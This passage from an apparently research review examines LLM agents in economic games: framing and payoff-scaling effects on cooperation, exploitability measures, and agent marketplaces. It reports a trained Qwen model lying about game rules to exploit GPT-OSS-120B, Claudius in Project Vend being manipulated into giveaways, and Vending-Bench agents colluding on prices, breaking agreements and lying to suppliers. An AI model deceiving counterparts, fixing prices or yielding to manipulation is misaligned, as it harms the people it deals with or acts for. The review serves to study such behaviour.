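Ferraz and colleagues tested the noise explanation by giving four open-weight models all 144 two-player games in which each player has two actions and ranks the four outcomes from 1 to 4. They fitted a logit curve to the choices, assuming that the opponent chose at random. Three of the models responded to the payoff difference about twice as strongly as people did, and chose at chance when the difference was zero.

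Quantal response predicts that pattern, so noise probably explains much of these models' departure from equilibrium. But only a few of the 144 games are social dilemmas, so a good fit across all 144 could hide an unusual response to cooperation. Ferraz and colleagues also used a simple classifier to read the models' internal activations. It identified which action a model's own payoffs favoured, but did no better than chance at identifying which action the opponent's payoffs favoured. This is only weak evidence against altruism, because an altruist needs to know how its own choice affects the opponent, which the classifier didn't test.

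Fitting a model to choices also doesn't identify the mechanism that produced them. The base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 chose almost identically in these games, but after controlling for the actual payoffs, the strength of the internal payoff signal predicted choices only in the tuned version.

A stable concern for others should at least produce consistent choices. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) asked four models to divide 100 points between themselves and another agent 25 times, at varying exchange rates. They scored the choices for consistency on a scale where 1 means that a single objective could explain them all. The models' average scores ranged from 0.968 to 0.999, compared with 0.860 to 0.967 in comparable human studies.

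These scores are evidence against large random errors, but a player that kept every point would also score 1. Each model could also see its earlier answers, which makes it easy to keep applying one rule. Llama and Qwen became less consistent when the experimenters asked for all 25 decisions at once. In a separate set of games, offering multiple-choice answers instead of open ones significantly changed the models' choices about half the time. Assigned personas changed their preferences without reducing their consistency. A model can thus apply one objective consistently within one prompt and a different objective in the next.

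Ross and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt weights directly, using the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The models they could analyse generally had lower envy weights than people, meaning they accepted lower offers, and similar or higher guilt weights. A guilt weight above 2/5 would predict cooperation with a known cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma, but the study did not include that game. Generous offers also don't necessarily indicate guilt, because a selfish proposer who fears rejection makes them too. Most of the models, which date from 2023 and early 2024, did not behave consistently across the study's economic settings, so their fitted weights may not predict behaviour in another game.

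Public goods games test more cleanly whether an agent dislikes inequality. When each token returns 0.4 to every player, a player who contributes one loses 0.6 whatever the others do. A strong enough dislike of being ahead makes contributions depend on what others give, whereas payoff noise and a fixed weight on others' points do not. Teo told models the average contribution of the other players. For each extra token in that average, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave 0.47 to 0.70 more, depending on temperature, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model gave 0.12 to 0.23 more. The larger model's response is close to the range of 0.5 to 0.7 for human conditional cooperators. It is consistent with inequity aversion, but a model that had learned to stay near any number in the prompt would respond similarly.

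### Cooperation that depends on two words

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos propose a third explanation, that the words "Cooperate" and "Defect" activate a cooperative tendency inside the model, which overrides the choice the payoffs favour. In their 50-round prisoner's dilemma, the original prompt names the game, states that mutual defection is the equilibrium, and tells each player to maximize its own payoff. They then removed the equilibrium statement and the game's name in turn, rescaled the payoffs, and finally renamed the actions. The table gives the first player's cooperation rate in per cent when the models answered without reasoning.

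| Version of the game | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Without the equilibrium statement | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| Neutral description of the game | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Neutral description, rescaled payoffs | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Actions called "Circle" and "Square" | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

Full cooperation in a repeated game is not by itself a mistake, since each copy may be protecting its future earnings. The last row is more informative. Renaming the actions doesn't change the incentives, yet cooperation in the three larger models falls by roughly half or more, which neither noise nor a preference over payoffs would predict. Llama-3-8B also responded to wording, but in the opposite direction. It defected when the prompt presented a prisoner's dilemma and cooperated much more when the same payoffs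 appeared as an unnamed task.

With neutral labels, the larger models still cooperated between 36 and 52 per cent of the time, about what a nearly random player would produce. This probably isn't payoff-sensitive noise, though. When the experimenters made the models always give their most probable answer, Qwen2.5-72B cooperated in every round of the neutral version, while Qwen2.5-32B cooperated in 8 per cent. Each result comes from a single run, and a model that sees its own past moves may keep repeating them.

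Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also generated six social dilemmas with random payoffs and neutral labels, in which the larger models cooperated between 0 and 39 per cent of the time. Llama-3-8B cooperated 95 per cent of the time in one dilemma and almost never in four others. The payoffs don't obviously explain the difference.

People also respond to a game's name. In *The Name of the Game* (2004), Liberman, Samuels and Ross found that subjects cooperated far more in a "Community Game" than in the same game when it was called the "Wall Street Game". People can infer from a label what behaviour others expect, and someone who cares about others may use that information. The label test therefore shows that payoffs alone don't explain a model's cooperation, but it doesn't rule out a preference that certain words trigger.

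Most of the evidence for a specific internal mechanism comes from Llama-3-8B. Researchers found a direction in the model's internal activations that separated contrasting prompts. Fixing the activations at different points along this direction, in one layer and at one position in the text, moved the probability of cooperating from 0 to 0.925. The direction clearly affects the choice, but it is less clear what it represents. In the stag hunt, it moved the model towards hunting hare, the safe choice that leaves a partner who hunts stag with nothing, whereas concern for others should move it towards stag.

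Repeating the extraction on new prompts produced a nearly unrelated direction that had little effect under the same test, so calling the tendency a "circuit" suggests a more precisely located mechanism than the evidence supports. The researchers found similar internal patterns in Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B but did not intervene on them.

The larger models always cooperated with one another but almost always defected when their counterpart was Llama-3-8B. An altruist with *a* above 1/4 would have kept cooperating even with a defector. The larger models' defection is consistent with inequity aversion, self-interested reciprocity, or a habit of cooperating that certain words trigger and a record of defections can override.

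### What step-by-step reasoning changes

In the original game, asking the models to reason before answering removed most of this cooperation. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos report a distance from equilibrium that runs from 0, when both players always defect, to 2, when both always cooperate. The table shows half that distance as a percentage, which equals the cooperation rate if both copies cooperate equally often and slightly overestimates it otherwise.

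| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning | Optional private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2 | 2 | 22 |
| Llama-3-70B | 100 | 0 | 47 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 22 | 42 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 15 | 67 |

Step-by-step reasoning eliminated cooperation in Llama-3-70B and most of it in the two Qwen models. Results for Qwen2.5-32B varied so much between runs that some runs must have stayed largely cooperative. Cooperation fell less when the prompt said that the model "may reason privately", perhaps because this wording made reasoning optional.

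These results contradict one of the paper's main claims. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos argue that a correction in the model's last layer predicts how it plays after step-by-step reasoning. Llama-3-70B's final layer gives cooperation a probability of 0.82, the highest of the three models they examined, and they say this corresponds to "full cooperation". But the distance they report for that model is 0.00, which means full defection.

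A fall in cooperation after reasoning is also weak evidence about why the model cooperated before. Reasoning could correct random errors, override a reaction to a word, or make the model follow its instruction to maximize its own payoff. We would clearly expect cooperation to survive only if it came from a stable concern for others and the instruction didn't displace that concern.

Some reasoning models keep cooperating. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) adapted a human experiment that told players in some sessions the number of rounds and players in others the probability of a further round. A one-round game is the same as a game with a continuation probability of zero. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, both reasoning models, cooperated in at most 3.1 per cent of choices under either description. Claude 3.7, which also reasoned before answering, cooperated in 25 per cent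 of choices when told there was one round and 62.5 per cent when told the probability of a further round was zero.

Claude 3.5's cooperation rate rose from 37.5 to 100 per cent when a one-round game was described as having a zero probability of continuing. The second figure is well above the 50 per cent bound. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning continuation triggers cooperation even when its probability is zero. Their human subjects cooperated at about the same rate under both descriptions, 10.3 and 9.2 per cent. The model figures are based on about 32 choices each, and the sessions also differed in the other games they contained, so the description may not account for the whole gap.

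### Making the same game larger or smaller

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the incentives unchanged but multiplies the loss from each mistake by that number. In quantal response, this is equivalent to multiplying λ. The noisy players who cooperate 37 per cent of the time in the one-round dilemma would cooperate only about 2 per cent of the time if all payoffs were ten times larger. A noise-free player with either form of concern for others would make the same choices as before, because the losses and gains it weighs grow in proportion.

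Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested five commercial models by having copies of each play a ten-round dilemma with actions called "Option A" and "Option B". They multiplied the payoffs by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate varied by only 8 percentage points across these scales. Grok 4.20's ranged from 27 to 91 per cent, as it mostly defected at the smallest stakes and mostly cooperated at ordinary ones. GPT-5.4 Nano also cooperated more as the stakes rose, within a range of 44 to 68 per cent.

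Adding noise to a fixed preference doesn't explain Grok's change. If the preference favours cooperation, smaller stakes should lower the cooperation rate towards 50 per cent but never far below it. If the preference favours defection, larger stakes should never raise it above 50 per cent. Repetition and averaging across prompts make this argument less exact, but the change is very large.

Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including the rarity of payoffs below 1 in training text and the parts of the prompt that stay the same size while the payoffs shrink. One of these parts told the model that it was cooperative or selfish. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. Qwen3 did so at every scale, by 68 percentage points on average at the larger ones. The prompt described a criminal interrogation, where a "cooperative" suspect might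 be one who confesses, but confessing usually counts as defection in this game. If the models read the word that way, their answers would reflect an ordinary meaning of "cooperative" and provide little evidence about concern for the other player.

### Recalling an answer instead of working it out

In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo offers a broader account based on bounded rationality, the idea that people approximate because they can't carry out every calculation. In this account, human choices equal the game-theoretic answer plus a systematic deviation. A language model facing a famous game can recall the answer from its training text, so its deviation should be close to zero.

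Llama-3-8B's play fits recall, since the model defects when the prompt identifies the prisoner's dilemma and much less when it doesn't. The three larger models count against the prediction, because they cooperated in every round of perhaps the best-known game in the field, even though the prompt stated the equilibrium. Training text also contains many arguments for cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, so a model that recalls familiar material may well recall one of those.

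One of Teo's proposed tests is to paraphrase the game and see whether the choice stays the same. That test is useful even if the theory is wrong, but paraphrasing alone can't distinguish noise from a preference, because both predict no change. The experimenter also has to vary the payoffs and the counterpart. The table below shows what each explanation predicts for the one-round dilemma, except where a record of earlier play matters.

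| Change | Payoff-sensitive noise | Altruism | Inequity aversion | Response to wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral action labels | No change | No change | No change | Possibly a large change |
| All payoffs ten times larger | Less cooperation | Same preferred action, with fewer errors | Same preferred action, with fewer errors | No change, unless the numbers act as a cue |
| Cooperation helps the counterpart more, at the same private cost | No change | More cooperation | Depends on who ends up ahead | No change, if the description stays the same |
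| Counterpart more likely to cooperate | Less cooperation | Cooperation may stop if *a* is between 1/4 and 2/3 | Cooperation may start if β is above 2/5 | Little change, unless the record of past moves acts as a cue |
| Reasoning before the choice | Less cooperation if reasoning reduces errors | Cooperation persists | Cooperation with cooperators persists | Often less cooperation, but reasoning may repeat the cue |

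## How a selfish counterpart exploits a cooperative agent

An altruistic agent may keep cooperating with a defector because it values the defector's points. A model that reacts to wording may do the same because the prompt still offers an action called "Cooperate". In the prisoner's dilemma, either kind of agent gets nothing from cooperating with a defector, while the defector collects 5 points a round. How much a cooperative agent can lose depends on the game, whether it reacts to its counterpart's actions, and whether it believes what its counterpart says.

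### Measuring exploitability

In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the standard measure of a strategy's exploitability is how much more a best responder wins against it than it could win against perfect play. A player who always chooses rock in rock-paper-scissors loses every round to a player who always chooses paper. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss is worth −1, the exploitability of always choosing rock is 1 point a round, which is both the winner's gain and the loser's loss.

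In a prisoner's dilemma, a counterpart can gain a lot while reducing the agent's payoff only slightly, or hurt both the agent and itself. Piche and colleagues note that a worst-case guarantee is not straightforward to define for such games, so they test agents against particular selfish opponents. A researcher has to choose the opponent, the payoff to compare the agent's with, and whether to measure the agent's loss or the opponent's gain. Researchers have not agreed on a single measure because different choices can lead to different rankings of the same agents.

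An agent's security level is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always defects gets at least 1 point per round, which is the most any strategy can guarantee, so the security level over ten rounds is 10. This level is a natural baseline for measuring exploitability. Exploitability is how far an agent's payoff falls below the baseline when its counterpart plays to gain at its expense, reported with the counterpart's gain from doing so.

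| Strategy over ten rounds | Points against a constant defector | Shortfall from security level | Best responder's points | Points against the best responder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 10 | 50 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 9 | 1 | 32 | 27 |
| Always defect | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The best response to an unconditional cooperator is to defect every time, which earns 50 points instead of the 30 available from cooperating. The best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, when tit-for-tat can no longer retaliate. That earns 32 points, only 2 more than cooperating throughout, and tit-for-tat still gets 27. A constant defector can hold tit-for-tat to 9 points, the lowest score any counterpart can force on it, but earns only 14 itself.

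An agent can be exploited even when its shortfall is zero. Suppose an agent ignores occasional defections, and its counterpart defects in two rounds out of ten. The counterpart earns 34 points, more than any strategy could earn against tit-for-tat. The agent earns 24, well above its security level of 10, so it has no shortfall. Even an agent that never retaliates falls below that level only if its counterpart defects in at least seven rounds.

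In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measure exploitation by the payoff gap between the players. This gap is easy to compute but doesn't show whether the players did well. Two players who always defect have a gap of zero, although each would have earned three times as much if both had cooperated.

### Three games with different temptations

Piche and colleagues built a testbed of three two-player games, each lasting ten rounds. The first is the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above. In the other two, players divide goods that they value differently, so they do best on average by giving each item to whoever values it more.

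In Split No-Comm, the players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls in each round without exchanging messages. Every item is worth either 1 or 10 points to each player, and both players see all the values. One type of item is always worth more to the first player, another is worth more to the second, and the third is worth the same to both.

Each player states how many items of each type it wants to keep. If the two claims add up to no more than ten, both players get what they claimed. Otherwise the game divides the items in proportion to the claims. With a quantity *q* and claims *a* and *b*, the first player receives

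*qa* / max(*q*, *a* + *b*)

Claims of 10 and 5, for example, yield about 6.7 and 3.3 items. A player who claims everything therefore gets at least half of everything, which is worth 82.5 points a round on average. This is both the security level and the payoff when both players defect. Each of two cooperators takes the type that only it values highly, and they split the third type equally. Each earns 105 or 150 points, depending on the value of the third type, for an average of 127.5.

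In Trust-and-Split, players divide only ten coins, but they also have private information and can talk. Each player receives a hidden hand of rock, paper or scissors. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. Each player sends a message, then claims coins under the same division rule, and sees both hands afterwards. If both honestly reveal their hands and give all the coins to the winner, each earns 100 points in half the rounds and nothing in the rest, for an average of 50. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins a round and averages 27.5 points, which is again the security level.

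### What defectors gain and cooperators lose

In Split No-Comm, Piche and colleagues wrote the cooperator and the defector as fixed rules. Trust-and-Split involves conversation, so they trained the players instead, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They rewarded the cooperators for the sum of both players' points and the defectors for their own points only. The table gives average points per round. The Trust-and-Split averages cover eight training runs for each kind of agent.

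| | Prisoner's dilemma | Split No-Comm | Trust-and-Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of two cooperators | 3 | 127.5 | 49.9 |
| Each of two defectors | 1 | 82.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperator against a defector | 0 | 68.3 | 17.5 |
| Defector against a cooperator | 5 | 141.7 | 50.6 |
| Defector's gain over cooperating | 2 | 14.2 | 0.7 |
| Cooperator's loss | 3 | 59.2 | 32.4 |

In Trust-and-Split, an agent gains almost nothing by defecting, but the cooperator loses about 65 per cent of its payoff and ends up 10 points below its security level.

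The rules account for most of this imbalance. When the defector holds the winning hand, a cooperator gives it all the coins anyway. The defector gains from defecting only when it holds the losing hand. It then takes five coins that are worth 1 point each to it and 10 each to the cooperator. Averaged over both kinds of round, defection should raise the defector's score by 2.5 points and lower the cooperator's by 25. The trained cooperators lost more than that, which suggests they sometimes claimed too few coins even with a winning hand.

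In Split No-Comm, defection raises the defector's payoff by 11 per cent and lowers the cooperator's by 46 per cent. In Trust-and-Split, it lowers the cooperator's payoff by about two-thirds. A company that monitored only its own agent's score in either game might see little difference between an agent that shared fairly and one that took everything, despite the large loss to the company on the other side.

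Because the gain from defecting is small, even a modest risk of losing the partner's cooperation in later rounds would deter a well-informed selfish player from defecting in Trust-and-Split. An unconditional cooperator poses no such risk. Even agents trained with Advantage Alignment, a method for teaching reciprocity, exploited unconditional cooperators in both division games.

### A small model learns to mislead a larger one

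The cooperators in these pairings were rules or specially trained models. Piche and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in 2025, without training it to cooperate. They froze its parameters and trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against it in Trust-and-Split, rewarding Qwen only for its own points.

Qwen did poorly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to earn more than GPT-OSS-120B, and the gap then widened. Each training run took about 56 hours on a single H100 GPU, so a small company could afford this kind of attack.

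In some conversations, Qwen misrepresented the rules. Suppose GPT-OSS-120B holds rock and Qwen holds scissors. Rock wins, so the coins are worth more to GPT-OSS-120B. Qwen replies that scissors beat rock, so the coins are worth more to Qwen and GPT-OSS-120B should claim fewer. GPT-OSS-120B accepts the argument. If it gives up all ten coins, it gets nothing instead of the 100 points it would have earned from an honest division, and Qwen gets 10 points. GPT-OSS-120B could have guaranteed itself 50 points in that round by claiming everything.

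GPT-OSS-120B could have rejected this claim by applying the rules of rock-paper-scissors, without seeing its counterpart's cards or judging its character. In the example that Piche and colleagues examine, the model's reasoning focused on arithmetic and did not consider that its counterpart might be deceiving it.

The result has several limits. GPT-OSS-120B ran at low reasoning effort, and it might have detected such a simple falsehood with more reasoning. The training used only three random seeds. The evidence of lying comes from individual conversations, which can't show how much of the gap came from lies and how much from greedy claims. A similar experiment against GPT-5 nano, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5 model, also produced a widening gap after about 150 steps, but it used a single seed and low reasoning effort.

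The victim was frozen, so only its counterpart could learn. This is a reasonable model of deployment, where companies often use models whose parameters stay fixed for months while anyone with access can practise against them. The experiment is less informative about a first meeting between two agents that have never trained against each other.

### Giving, believing and not noticing

Agents can lose to a selfish counterpart through three different weaknesses, and a single defection test may miss two of them.

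An unconditional giver cooperates even when it knows that its counterpart is defecting. The rule-based cooperator in Split No-Comm is the clearest example, and the trained cooperators in Trust-and-Split probably had this weakness too. Selfish agents trained in self-play on Trust-and-Split generally told the truth about their hands and then claimed all the coins, so a cooperator could lose to them without being deceived. Testing an agent against a counterpart that always defects is enough to reveal unconditional giving.

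A credulous agent would protect itself if it knew the truth, but it believes false claims about the rules, the counterpart's intentions or the wishes of third parties. Testing for credulity requires a counterpart that can talk, because an inequity-averse agent could pass every test against a silent defector and still lose to one that falsely promised to cooperate.

Some agents fail to notice defection, or notice it and do nothing. An occasional defector exposes this weakness better than a constant one, whose behaviour is hard to miss. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the 100-round games in *Nicer Than Humans*, where Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated against opponents with low defection rates. The models' choices alone don't show whether they overlooked the defections or forgave them, but an experimenter could find out by asking each model how often its counterpart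 had defected.

Forgiveness is useful because a counterpart may defect by mistake. Akata and colleagues observed that GPT-4 refused to cooperate again after one defection. This protected it from exploitation but also prevented cooperation from resuming after a mistake. How forgiving an agent should be depends on how often real mistakes happen and how much a selfish counterpart could gain by imitating them.

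### When one side believes an announcement

Shi and colleagues tested credulity in groups of five agents that announced their plans before acting. In their version of the Diner's Dilemma, each agent orders a cheap or an expensive meal and all five split the bill. Everyone earns 3 points if all order cheap meals and 2 if all order expensive ones, but an agent always earns more by ordering the expensive meal. Ordering it guarantees an agent at least 2 points, which is the security level.

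In each of ten rounds, the agents wrote a private plan, took turns making a public announcement, and then chose a meal. Afterwards, they saw everyone's choices and payoffs and rated their trust in each of the other agents. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick, and instructed each model to maximize its own outcome.

When a single Llama agent played with four GPT-5.2 agents and announced first, it earned an average of 0.82 points a round, while the GPT agents earned 2.37. With four Claude agents, Llama earned 0.02 and the Claude agents 2.62. These averages are consistent with the GPT and Claude agents always ordering expensive meals, and Llama ordering cheaply in about 31 per cent of rounds with GPT and 52 per cent with Claude. Each cheap order left Llama 3.8 points worse off than an expensive one would have, and each of the other four agents 1.2 points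 better off.

Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to how the models interpreted announcements. Llama behaved as if an announced cheap meal were a commitment, whereas GPT and Claude behaved as if announcements were not binding. Llama did even worse when it spoke last, after hearing all the others, earning 0.23 points among GPT agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. An agent that followed announcements would do worse after hearing more of them.

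Llama's play with its own copies complicates this explanation. Five Llama agents almost always announced expensive meals and then ordered cheap ones, earning 2.99 points each. They clearly didn't follow one another's announcements. Llama may have tended to order cheap meals whatever others announced, in addition to partly relying on GPT's and Claude's announcements. It was also slow to respond to defection, since the gap lasted for all ten rounds even though Llama saw the outcome of each one.

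The effect depends heavily on the game. In the public goods game, the largest gap was 0.45 points, and gaps were small in games where following an announcement transferred little from one player to another.

### Bargaining with real goods

Exploitation is harder to identify in marketplaces because people disagree about what an item is worth. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees without consulting the employees once bargaining began. In two of the four parallel markets, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5, its strongest model at the time, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

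Opus sold the same items for $2.68 more than Haiku and bought them for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, and a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Yet people rated the two models' deals as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 meant balanced. An owner, like an agent, may therefore fail to notice the loss.

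The price gap came from which model people had, and it is evidence of unequal bargaining skill more than of exploited generosity. Anyone in the market could refuse a deal and keep their property, so the security level was the value of not trading. The price differences don't show that Haiku's users fell below that level. Telling agents to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices once Anthropic accounted for the sellers' higher asking prices.

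Counting completed deals would not reveal whether a selfish agent is exploiting a cooperative one. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told pairs of models to be greedy, fair or selfless and had them bargain over $10 for up to five rounds. Greedy proposers and selfless responders reached a deal in 95 per cent of games. Both greedy and selfless agents produced less extreme outcomes than the experimenters expected of people with those traits. Yadav and colleagues suggest that preference tuning moderated the agents' behaviour, but they did not test that explanation.

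### A shopkeeper that wanted to please

In 2025, Anthropic put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic instructed the model, nicknamed Claudius, to make a profit. The customers were Anthropic employees, many of whom tried to get it to misbehave. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that employees talked Claudius into issuing many discount codes and giving away items, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, Claudius announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

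Claudius had recognized the problem and still went back to giving, which suggests that credulity was not the only cause. Anthropic speculates that training as a helpful assistant made Claudius too willing to grant requests. Some of its losses had other causes, such as setting prices without checking what goods cost and ignoring an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that sold online for $15. Better memory and tools might have prevented those mistakes without making it less generous.

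The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, along with better tools and instructions. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared in this phase. Claudius also had a manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, which was supposed to stop it from giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. The two agents ran on the same model and shared many of the same weaknesses, so a supervisor built from the model it supervises may not protect against those weaknesses.

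Claudius remained easy to deceive. One employee claimed, without evidence, that an entire part of the company had voted for a particular name for the chief executive. Claudius accepted this and, by the end of the exchange, had announced that an employee named Mihir was the actual chief executive. At the *Wall Street Journal*, where reporters tested a similar installation, Claudius gave away nearly all its stock within days, including a PlayStation 5, according to the newspaper's account republished by To Vima.

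The customers in these tests were humans trying to find faults. Their success shows how much a determined counterpart could extract from the models of 2025, but not how often ordinary customers would try. Anthropic found that one effective remedy was to require Claudius to research prices and delivery times before answering a request. A rule like this limits both generosity and credulity, because the agent has to check a claim before acting on it.

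### Frontier models that are harder to exploit

Newer models generally do not let themselves be exploited in this way. When Shi and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 in the same group, both ordered the expensive meal every round, so neither exploited the other. Because they did not cooperate, each earned exactly 2 points, its security level, although 3 were available.

Claude Opus 4.6 was the most cooperative of Affonso's 25 models in the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, but it left Llama with almost nothing in the Diner's Dilemma. A model's high cooperation rate in one game therefore doesn't show that others can exploit it, or even that it won't exploit them.

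Vending-Bench 2, from the evaluation company Andon Labs, tests models over a longer period by having them run a vending machine business for a simulated year. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page lists adversarial suppliers among the difficulties. TechFeed reports that Claude Opus 5 started with $500 and finished five runs with an average of about $11,182. It is very unlikely to have earned that much by accepting every bad offer.

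In the Arena version, several models compete in one location and can email, trade with and pay one another. A July 2026 match included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the others agreed (Reece, 2026, citing TechCrunch). At one cent below the agreed minimum, it could win customers from any competitor that kept the agreement.

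GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Kimi K3 may have been worse at running the business, so the final balances don't measure how much it lost to broken promises. The agreement was to fix prices. Keeping it would have helped the rival sellers at their customers' expense, so an agent that broke it was not necessarily less prosocial overall.

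An earlier Claude model had behaved similarly. Futurism reported that it formed a cartel, directed competitors to expensive suppliers, and sold chocolate bars at a large markup to competitors desperate for stock. Andon Labs later wrote in *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* that Claude Opus 4.8 had largely abandoned such tactics, but that Claude Fable 5 had returned to them. Fable 5 falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price.

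Opus 4.8's better conduct may have made it easier to exploit. It scored lower on Vending-Bench than Opus 4.7, and according to a post reproduced by Backlist, the model's system card (the developer's published safety assessment) lists weak robustness against adversarial agents among the reasons. One model can't establish that honesty makes an agent easier to exploit, since many things change between releases. An agent can also refuse to lie and still check what others tell it, so honesty doesn't necessarily make it exploitable. But the case suggests that developers who train a model not to deceive should separately test whether others can deceive it.

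These tests probably underestimate what a determined opponent could achieve. The opponents in the Arena were other released models, which had not been trained to beat a particular competitor. Qwen lost to GPT-OSS-120B at first and found the false claim about scissors only through repeated play against that model. A frontier model that does well against unfamiliar opponents could have a similar weakness that appears only when someone trains an agent to look for it.

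## Cooperation over repeated rounds

In a repeated game, each move is evidence about the player who made it. Suppose a counterpart is either reliable, cooperating in 95 per cent of rounds, or an opportunist, cooperating in half of them. Both are equally likely at the start. Each cooperative move multiplies the odds that the counterpart is reliable by 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, so after five in a row the odds are about 25 to 1. A single defection then multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, cutting them to about 2.5 to 1. A player who expects to be judged this way has a reason to reciprocate, and a longer record should help everyone tell reliable partners from opportunists.

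The same reactions can turn one defection into many. If two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, while the first returns to cooperating. They then take turns defecting, and each averages 2.5 points a round instead of 3. After the same mistake, two players who punish permanently end up with 1 point each a round.

Players cooperate more over a long game if they recover quickly from breakdowns. Suppose mutual cooperation breaks down with probability *e* in any round, and players who have stopped cooperating resume with probability *r*. Over a long game, the share of rounds with cooperation approaches *r*/(*r* + *e*). If *e* is 0.02, that share is 91 per cent when *r* is 0.2, 50 per cent when *r* is 0.02, and 9 per cent when *r* is 0.002. A model that sees the past eighty rounds keeps reading about a defection for eighty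 rounds, compared with two rounds for a model that sees only the past two. If the longer record makes the model slower to resume cooperating, cooperation can fall sharply.

### The memory curse

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues had copies of seven open-weight models play each other with 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 past rounds visible. In the prompt, they told each player that there was a 99 per cent chance of another round and that it should maximize its long-run payoff. They ran each combination three times.

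The experiments used four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, players earned 200 points each for mutual cooperation and 100 each for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector earned 300 and the cooperator 0. The public goods game had three players, and each contributed unit returned half a unit to each player. In the traveler's dilemma, only the highest of four possible claims counted as cooperation. In the trust game, two players chose at the same time. They earned 10 each for mutual cooperation and 4 each for mutual defection, but only the first player could gain by defecting on a cooperator.

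The table gives cooperation rates in per cent for models that reasoned before choosing.

| Past rounds visible | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, prisoner's dilemma | 2.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 36.2 | 23.4 | 16.7 | 12.3 | 20.6 |
| Gemma-3-12B, trust game | 1.4 | 0.1 | 51.2 | 44.9 | 31.8 | 20.4 | 11.8 | 9.5 |
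| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 98.7 | 57.6 | 14.8 | 14.4 | 7.3 |

Some memory clearly helps, since most models cooperate little when they see no past rounds, but showing them more than a few rounds often reduces cooperation. GPT-OSS-20B cooperates 84.9 per cent of the time when it sees three past rounds, but loses most of that cooperation when it sees five. Without written reasoning, its cooperation declines similarly, from 99.1 per cent with one visible round to 25.3 per cent with eighty.

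Gemma-3-12B's behaviour in the prisoner's dilemma stays the same once it can see at least one past round, but in the trust game it loses most of its cooperation. Stability therefore depends on both the model and the game. Liu and colleagues call a combination of model and game "immune" if cooperation stays at 95 per cent or more, and they count ten such combinations. They call the other 18 "cursed", though the size of the decline varies widely among them. As the number of visible rounds in the trust game rises from two to eighty, Mistral-7B's cooperation falls by 3 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 85.

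Results also vary more between runs when models see a longer history. In the public goods game, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 0.2 points across runs with two visible rounds and 24.0 with eighty. Slow recovery from defection would produce this pattern, because an early defection could then affect cooperation for most of a run. With only three runs per combination, the exact averages for long histories are unreliable.

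### Testing the proposed cause

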